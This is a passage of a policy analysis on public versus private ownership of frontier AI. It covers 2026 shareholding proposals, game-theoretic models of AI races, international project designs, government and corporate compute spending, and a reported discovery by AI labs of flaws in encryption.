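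Switzerland has since tried something similar. Public servants and university researchers there built Apertus, a language model, on public supercomputers using appropriately licensed data. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they think it is far better on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European law. They hope that public models will set a standard that private ones must meet to win business. This could work for privacy or copyright, which customers and ministries may consider when choosing a model. It is much less likely to stop a company from training a dangerous frontier model, because the public model doesn't compete at the frontier and the government would control only its own model's training.

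Others think a competitor is not enough. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be allowed to control. He attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic, under which, as he describes it, regulators would block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He unfairly treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms lawful. His better argument is about people who work on AI while believing it might kill everyone. The public can't see inside the companies, so it can't tell whether they are building an "extinction machine" or exaggerating their products' power to attract investors.

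Nationalization would put the government in charge of training, but it wouldn't by itself let the public see the work, since officials could classify it. Ackerman's complaint about secrecy therefore supports inspections and compulsory disclosure at least as well as it supports public ownership. The argument about motives supports public ownership more directly. Gizmodo, which wanted Bernie Sanders to call for outright nationalization, argued that owners set on getting rich will never put the public interest first. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) also argued for going further than Sanders, and said that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly call even partial nationalization unfair.

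### The shareholding proposals of 2026

On June 18, 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in stock rather than cash. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* explains that the bill covers data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services, and that companies that reached the threshold later would also have to pay. A company with other large businesses would have to split off its AI business, so that the public received shares only in the AI business.

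The shares would go into a fund that Bernie Sanders's Senate office values at $7 trillion. The office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual dividend of 5% could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right at that valuation, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. The payments would fall if share prices fell.

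The fund would also have a political purpose, unlike an ordinary investment fund. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would vote the fund's shares to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The senator wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board, and says Americans must be able to slow AI down.

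The bill would therefore only partly change who decides on training. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needed a majority but couldn't force one through against united private shareholders. It might stop a training run by refusing to approve the budget, for example, but it couldn't order a company to start one. Owning shares also wouldn't give the government its own copy of the model. The project would remain private, with a public veto. The bill is unlikely to take effect soon. Roll Call gave it little chance in a Republican Congress, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

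President Trump's idea was much vaguer. On June 5, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), he told reporters that companies could give "pieces" to the American public, making it a partner in their success. He cited the government's stake in Intel, which he said had made the country about $50 billion. Asked whether Americans would receive dividends, he answered, "We'll see." He said nothing about votes, board seats or training.

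Trump also said he had spoken with all the companies, which surprised some of them, according to four people quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). As of July, the White House had released no details. Judging by his remarks, the plan would change only who gets the profits. He suggested that sharing them would make Americans like AI more, which would make it politically easier to develop it faster.

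The third proposal came from Altman. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Quartz (2026) describes a plan for each of the major American developers, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, to put 5% into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents dividends from the state's oil revenue. It was not clear whether any of the others would agree. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* says Altman had raised the idea with Trump, two cabinet members and Bernie Sanders, but it was still at an early stage. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) says the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

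The reported plan is about money rather than control. The Next Web (2026) valued 5% of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, as under the Sanders bill, OpenAI's contribution would come to about $6 per American a year. The company had already proposed a public wealth fund in an April policy paper, but according to The Decoder, the paper didn't say who would finance the fund. On its page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

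Altman earlier said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, which would go much further than 5% because the government would be in charge of training. He did not propose this, however. Asked whether Washington might nationalize OpenAI, he said this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory" and called instead for a close partnership between governments and AI companies, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. Such a partnership could leave every decision about training with the company.

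### Objections to public ownership

A government that owns shares in a company it regulates has a reason to regulate it gently. When the 5% plan became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government an interest in that decision. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favor with the administration. Even a small stake could matter, because 2% of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026).

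Nathan Sanders and Schneier make the same objection to the senator's plan, although they share his aims. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, the fund hasn't made those companies greener, and Norway's dependence on them has held back its action on climate change. They expect an American fund to favor growth at its AI companies as much as private investors do.

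This is a serious problem for anyone who wants public shares to make AI safer. Unlike an ordinary fund, the Sanders commission would have a mandate to block harmful decisions, but it would also pay every American a dividend that depended on the companies' value. If the commission delayed a profitable model for six months, those payments could shrink, and voters would notice that more easily than an accident the delay had prevented. The two authors would rather keep the money separate from the control, by taxing the companies and building public models.

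Adam Thierer fears almost the opposite, that governments will direct the companies rather than serve them. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he opposes both "hard" nationalization and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that markets show which ideas work because many firms try different ones, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He expects government control to reduce competition and innovation and endanger free speech. To address concerns about wealth or safety, he prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

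The argument about innovation won't persuade people who think AI is already advancing too fast, since they would welcome a slower industry. It is stronger against governments that want a rapid national project and might commit all their money to one mistaken approach. Putting a 5% shareholding in the same category as a takeover is less convincing, because a small shareholder doesn't choose a company's technical approach. But Thierer, Schneier and Nathan Sanders all prefer taxes to shares for spreading the gains, though they disagree about how much the government should build. Taxes on profits would still give the government some interest in the companies' success, but that interest wouldn't depend on the share price of a few named firms.

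David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, also attacked the Sanders bill, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune describes the administration's own talks as being about companies handing over shares voluntarily. Voluntary transfers do differ from a compulsory tax, but a company waiting for permission to release a model may not feel entirely free to refuse.

The American Action Forum, a policy institute, makes a narrower objection to the bill. US antitrust law prohibits anyone from serving as a director of two competing companies, because companies that share directors may stop competing. Putting government representatives with the same instructions on every AI company's board could have a similar effect. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, but the institute doubts that anyone could enforce this ban.

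People who fear a race between companies would see such coordination as one of the main attractions of public ownership. No company can safely pause alone, but half the votes at every leading American developer might be enough to make them all pause together. But because a joint pause would be coordination between competitors, the clause meant to protect competition might prevent the commission from ordering one.

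## The case that rivalry matters more than ownership

A company that can't safely pause while its competitors carry on is in much the same position as a government whose foreign rival won't stop. Some writers conclude that it matters little whether a state or a company develops AI. They think the danger depends on how many projects are competing, how badly each wants the others not to win, and how much they know about each other's progress. They would therefore expect a government project and a company in the same race to take the same risks.

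### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team gets a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
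4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

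The maximum, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. If μ is 10, it can make up for only a tenth of that gap.

The model assumes that the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

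Suppose one team now cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

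se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the risk is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win. Each therefore bears less of the danger that its own corner-cutting adds, but cutting corners still improves its chances as much as before.

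The risks teams take depend on what they know about each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, to compensate. If everybody's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level, s, to the lead divided by the enmity, e. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try.

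The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI research as close to that condition, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers can now test their models against their rivals' public ones, so the other two columns are probably more realistic today.

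Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If capability matters a great deal (μ = 5, e = 0.5) and each team knows only its own, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

### Where ownership comes in

No term in these formulas stands for ownership. A government that takes over AI development changes the risk only if it changes the number of teams, their enmity, what they know, or how much skill matters. It may well change several of these in opposite directions. If Washington merged five companies into one military program, there would be fewer teams, but Beijing might fear losing to that program more than losing to any of the companies.

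Enmity can come from what a rival stands to lose, even without hatred. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries and gives a safe loser a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W plays the same role as enmity in the older model. A company that loses the race may lose its market, whereas a state may lose its independence, so enmity is probably higher between rival states than between companies in the same country.

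But the model assumes that ownership makes no difference, so it can't show that ownership doesn't matter. All the teams draw their capabilities from the same range, which rules out a state that is richer or clumsier than the companies, and they all understand the danger equally well. The model also leaves out misuse, including the danger that the winner will seize power. If a dictator's AI works as intended, the model counts that as a success, though one the other teams dislike.

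The case of a single team shows how much these assumptions matter. In the model, a lone team can't lose, so precautions don't reduce its chance of winning, and it chooses total safety. A real government agency with no competitors could still cause a disaster through ignorance or carelessness. The model covers only the danger that comes from hurry, which could be a large or small part of the total.

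### Two governments or a dozen companies

If the danger depends on how many teams are racing and how hostile they are to each other, it isn't obvious whether a race between governments would be worse than one between companies. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggested that governments might do better because a dozen private developers would find it harder to coordinate. Two governments can negotiate a treaty, watch each other and retaliate if one cheats, whereas any one of a dozen developers can spoil an agreement for the rest.

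In the simplest version of the 2013 model, where nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. By this rough measure, twelve companies would be safer than two governments only if the companies' enmity were less than a sixth of the governments'. That is possible, since Google would presumably much rather see OpenAI succeed than see everybody die.

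Bargaining between two governments may also be harder than Tomasik's comparison suggests. He himself quotes Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms control agreement had held back a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue at the time. And there may be more than two parties. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China but acknowledges that private actors and smaller states may be in it too.

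Unlike rival states, companies in the same country have a government that can make them all slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this could achieve. In its model, each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins every lab. The modeled chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

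The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. The size of these percentages is therefore not evidence about the real world. The model's contribution is a comparison between racing and a shared speed limit. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The same progress takes 69 months at the pace that would be best for the three labs jointly, and the risk is 6%.

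The gap is so wide because a racing lab will wait only for a large reduction in danger. Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize for arriving early. The rest arises because each lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds.

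By this reasoning, a dozen companies under a strict government could be safer than two governments with nobody above them, but only if the strict government limits how fast the companies develop AI. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no such limit, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Better safety work would still help, but the labs would undo part of the benefit by racing faster. Even after that response, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54% if every lab had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%.

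An agreement also changes the value of knowing what rivals are doing. In the 2013 model, knowledge is harmful because each team chooses only once and uses what it knows to decide how much risk to take. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can respond to each other over time. The longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more reason it has to break an agreement to go slowly. Secrecy between military programs would be particularly damaging if they were meant to restrain each other. It also wouldn't provide the safety that ignorance provides in the 2013 model, because each secret project would still know its own progress.

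Rivals are also less likely to help each other with safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Tomasik had pointed out that rivals who don't share safety research also don't share ideas for making AI more capable, which slows everyone's progress. He found the net effect unclear.

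### One Western project

A government could end the race between its own companies by merging them, as Aschenbrenner's project would. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines how this would affect rivalry at home and abroad.

Forethought expects that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits. It gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems for faults, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

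The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's compute might speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, which would let it slow down later, when precautions mattered most. This agrees with the 2013 model, in which a leader with a larger lead can take more care. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. The merged American project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. And if the US government had founded it to beat China, pausing would be politically difficult even with a large lead.

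The risk of theft is just as uncertain. A single project could have the best protection the government can offer, but it would also be a more valuable target, and foreign spies would try harder and start earlier.

Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which it describes as lower than many people's estimate. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing, but only if they believed that a merger would reduce racing overall. Forethought suspects that a merger would make the race with China worse. It also thinks that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. This is reasonable, but it doesn't much help a government that has to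 choose before it knows how well the project will be run.

### What a rival would do

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are much more confident that a national project would provoke China. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as the project's supporters believe, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could get into the project, China would keep up, and the United States would gain little. If they couldn't, China would have a reason to attack before the project was finished.

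The United States could avoid this trap if China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be nobody to race against. The United States could also try to hide the project, but enormous data centers are hard to hide. Or China might decide not to attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

States might race anyway. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard a Chinese success as just as bad as losing control (an enmity of 1), they will choose the 10% risk.

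Katzke and Futerman think this outcome is avoidable because the race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each side races only if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. Racing alone is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, so inspections that give even modest confidence would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

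The conclusion depends on how bad each government thinks racing is. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, p has to be above 1/2. If a government values winning alone more than mutual restraint, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections won't make it want to hold back. Supporters of an American project, such as Aschenbrenner, tend to think that the United States could win and keep control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman have to persuade them both that winning is dangerous and that cheating is easy to detect. Detection could also become harder if developers learn to train superintelligence in many scattered data centers instead of a few huge ones.

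In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect a national project to provoke China. They criticize a version in which the US government would gather chips and researchers at a compound in the American desert to win a monopoly on superintelligence. They point out that satellites could easily see the compound, and they don't believe China would wait to find out whether the United States would dominate it or lose control of the superintelligence.

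However, *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of sabotage as a possible source of stability, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might not try to dominate the others through AI if it expected them to disable its project, covertly or, as a last resort, by force. The paper argues that this is already the default situation between the great powers. To keep it from ending in war, the paper recommends inspections, clear warnings about how each side would respond, and building data centers far from cities.

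Attacking a rival's AI project is a risky way to prevent a race. A government has to recognize which project is dangerous and act neither too early nor too late, and its rival has to interpret the attack correctly. But Hendrycks and colleagues give a good reason to worry about a race, which is that competing governments might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for acceptable risk at three in a million when Manhattan Project scientists feared their bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

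Neither paper shows that private ownership would protect a project from foreign attack. If an American company were about to build superintelligence, China would have to assume that Washington could take it over, so private ownership would offer only limited reassurance. A national project whose declared aim was dominance would remove any doubt, so it would probably provoke a response sooner.

### Two attempts to escape the choice

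Two proposals try to reduce rivalry by sharing a project between countries. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development with one or more companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. China could buy shares too, perhaps with a 20% limit on any single country's stake. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from developing or selling anything dangerous, but it would promise not to nationalize them.

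*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows ideas from nuclear inspections and treaties. It also proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies, modeled on the program that developed the F-35 fighter. The partners would start with a pilot project and build a larger computing cluster at each stage. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it, so that other Western developers would have to join or build smaller models.

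The companies Bostrom describes would belong to their shareholders and manage their own research. But he thinks the host government would probably want full access to their most capable models, and it could halt their work, so a very close partnership might amount to a state-led project. The partnership Belfield describes would be more clearly state-led, because he expects Washington to make the final decisions and have the greatest access to the results.

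Their effects on rivalry differ mainly because Bostrom tries to make losing less painful, while Belfield tries to reduce the number of competitors. The 2013 model allows a rough comparison. With μ = 1 and nobody knowing any team's capability, five projects with an enmity of 1 have an 80% risk. If a partnership merged them into two hostile blocs, the risk would fall to 50%. With all five projects still running, the shareholdings in Bostrom's plan would have to cut enmity from 1 to 0.4 to reach the same risk.

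Bostrom admits that the chance to invest is not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make them hurry less. A share in the profits would do little to reassure a government that fears military defeat. He also describes a version with a single company, in which the host government would hold back competitors or let the company buy them. This would also reduce the number of Western projects, but he takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

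His plan also depends on foreigners trusting the American government. Singapore and Qatar had invested in Anthropic, but Washington still barred foreigners from two of the company's models in June 2026, which probably weakened that trust. Bostrom anticipates the problem and suggests stronger guarantees, such as building an AI company's data centers to shut down unless enough countries in a group keep sending approval. The United States seems unlikely to agree to this for a technology it considers vital to its defense.

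Belfield's plan has the opposite weakness. It might well end the race among Western companies and give them a comfortable lead, but it excludes China and would prolong the restrictions on selling it advanced chips. Belfield expects China to object but hopes the partnership would frighten it less than a purely American project, because Washington couldn't easily persuade a dozen allies to join a surprise attack in secret. The partners would also have to tell each other when a training run was due and what the safety tests had found, and they could share some of this with China.

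He ranks the allied project above both a private and a national one for safety, peacefulness and avoiding a harmful race, but last for feasibility. He ranks a national project first for security against theft and ahead of a private one for safety, but last for peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. These are his own judgments, and he says researchers disagree about them. He thinks a state would be more careful than a company but would alarm other states more, so rivalry doesn't settle the matter in favor of either owner.

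Goldstein and Salib (2025) would go further than either plan and have the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI lab. If this worked, it would reduce both the number of competitors and the hostility between them. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the danger of espionage. Bostrom thinks the two countries are far from closing their own projects in favor of a shared one, but might reconsider if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing could kill everyone.

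## Whether states have more resources and would build powerful AI first

How careful a state project would be matters less if no state is likely to build powerful AI first. People who expect a state to do so usually argue from money, as Altman did when he predicted that governments would have more resources than any private company. This claim is false if it means that governments now spend more on AI than companies do, but much more plausible if it means that they could choose to raise more.

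### What governments and companies spend

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which belonged to the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory and had 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips and was more than 50 times as powerful as Summit, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures, using public data on about 500 systems. The dataset includes systems that used AI chips and had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they started up.

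Companies owned 40% of this computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the data. The public sector's total computing power grew 1.8-fold a year and that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold, so the ratio of private to public capacity grew 1.5-fold a year. If that continued, the ratio would rise from four to one in 2025 to six to one in 2026, giving companies about 86% of the total.

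The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly right. The public sector figures also include universities, so governments' own share is smaller than the remaining 20%. A separate estimate by Epoch AI, based on chip purchases, also shows computing power concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

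According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. But that seems to include computing unrelated to AI. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, gives about 1.5% for all computing infrastructure and about 0.8% for the part related to AI. Epoch AI separated the two by extending the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributing everything above it to AI, so some ordinary office computers may have been counted as AI spending.

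Broader measures give larger numbers. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) says the five big cloud companies reported about $150 billion of capital spending in the same quarter, including what they build abroad. That equals about 2% of US GDP. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that worldwide AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP.

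| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | about 0.4% |
| Apollo program, peak year | about 0.4% |
| AI infrastructure in the United States, early 2026 | about 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure in the United States, early 2026 | 1.4–1.5% |
| Worldwide AI investment, 2026 | about 3% |

Private companies are already spending about twice as large a share of the American economy on AI as the government spent on the atomic bomb or the moon landings at their peak. Federal spending on AI is hard to total because it is spread across many agencies and some of it is classified. In July, the Genesis Mission, the closest thing to a national AI program, announced commitments of more than $800 million from its partners. OpenAI's president has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than 60 times as much.

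### What a government could raise

One percent of US GDP is a little over $300 billion. A government that spent that much in a year could pay for six times OpenAI's compute budget, or for more than 40 machines at the 2025 price of Colossus. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will cost $200 billion in hardware, which would leave about $100 billion for buildings, power and staff. Spending 1% of GDP on a single project would be unusual, but it is about a third of what the United States spends on defense.

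A government might also be able to keep spending for longer than companies can. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five big cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow, and Epoch AI doesn't expect financing to be the immediate obstacle. But the leading developers have been quadrupling their compute every year, and once they are using most of the world's supply, keeping that up would mean more than doubling AI investment annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Companies can probably pay for powerful AI if it needs two or three more years of compute growth at the present rate, but if it needs a hundred times as much money, a large state may be the only one able to pay for it.

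The supply of chips also limits what a government could buy. An extra $300 billion would equal almost a third of the world's annual AI investment, and developers' demand had already pushed up the price of renting chips by about 30% in 2026. If a government simply joined the bidding, it would push prices much higher, and its money would buy much less. Its legal powers would probably help it more than its budget, because it could require suppliers to fill its orders first or redirect existing computers.

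A government would have a lot of AI compute to redirect. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the AI compute in operation, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Companies use some of the rest to choose advertisements and videos for people's feeds. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and estimates that about 16 million of these were running worldwide. If three-quarters were in the United States, as in the sample that Pilz and colleagues collected, a government that seized half of those would have about 6 million, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. This calculation is crude, and the seizure would do enormous economic damage, but a frightened government wouldn't have to wait years for new data centers.

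Governments also have an advantage in getting electricity that doesn't appear in their budgets. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in 2025. The machine projected for 2030 would need 9,000 megawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. A government can grant permits, offer federal land and overrule local objections. But it can do all of this for a company too, and a company that can't get enough power in one place may be able to spread a training run over several sites.

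Governments also have secret data, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and the results of weapons tests. This data would help with military systems, but it's less clear that it would help build a more generally capable model.

Skilled staff are probably the state's worst shortage, and a government can compel them less easily than anything else a project needs. Meta's chief executive personally courted top researchers and offered them enormous pay, which a government department would struggle to match. In the 2025 forecasting workshop, four of the eleven participants pointed out that government laboratories were far behind the industry in compute and especially in talent. A takeover would bring in the researchers, but *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* records worries that many might resign or move to a foreign competitor. Military control might also exclude foreign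 nationals, who make up a substantial part of the leading companies' staff.

### China and the United Arab Emirates

American companies and the American government are separate enough to argue in public. In some other countries, it is harder to tell whether companies or the government is in charge.

In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, China has the second-largest share of AI supercomputing, at 15%, far behind the United States at 75%. The gap between the two countries' biggest sites is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. The Chinese government has tried to help by funding a domestic chip industry. In 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. That money has to last for years, while OpenAI planned to spend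 slightly more on compute in 2026 alone.

China's leading AI developers are mostly companies, and by the two-part test their projects count as private unless officials control training and take the model. But Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and the Communist Party has committees inside many of them. The Chinese government could probably gain both kinds of control faster and with less publicity than the US government could. A Chinese project might therefore start as private and become state-led shortly before it succeeded, and foreigners might not find out until later.

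The chairman of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that it will operate with several American companies. Epoch AI labels the campus "Public/Private", as it does the data centers of Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. The plan is for 5,000 megawatts, which by a very rough estimate could power the equivalent of 20 million H100s by 2030, about as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

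Still, the Emirates might host powerful AI without building it. OpenAI is meant to use Stargate UAE, a 1,000-megawatt part of the campus. A state that rents a data center to a foreign developer could threaten to evict it or ask for access to its models as part of the rent, but the state would still need its own researchers to train a leading model.

### The NSA's lead in cryptography

Tomasik and others who expected governments to build AGI had one example that did not depend on money. The National Security Agency (NSA) was thought to be far ahead of everyone else in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. It had a great many mathematicians, and it could read everything academics published while publishing little itself. One person who had worked in the field estimated the agency's lead at 20 to 30 years. If a state could stay that far ahead in one branch of mathematics, perhaps it could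 do the same in AI.

Recent events make it much less convincing that states would build powerful AI first. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the codes that keep internet traffic secure, while they were testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. According to the companies, they are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies told the government promptly and are withholding their methods.

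Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the organizations it advises to move quickly to the new standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the notice followed private warnings from the AI companies. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) overstates the notice, which mentioned only discoveries that affect the security of some systems now in use. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The article also reports that this "spooked" the NSA and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

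An agency that had known about the weaknesses for years would have had less reason to be alarmed. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also called the discovery new and valid. But Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he referred questions to the NSA when asked who had made the discovery.

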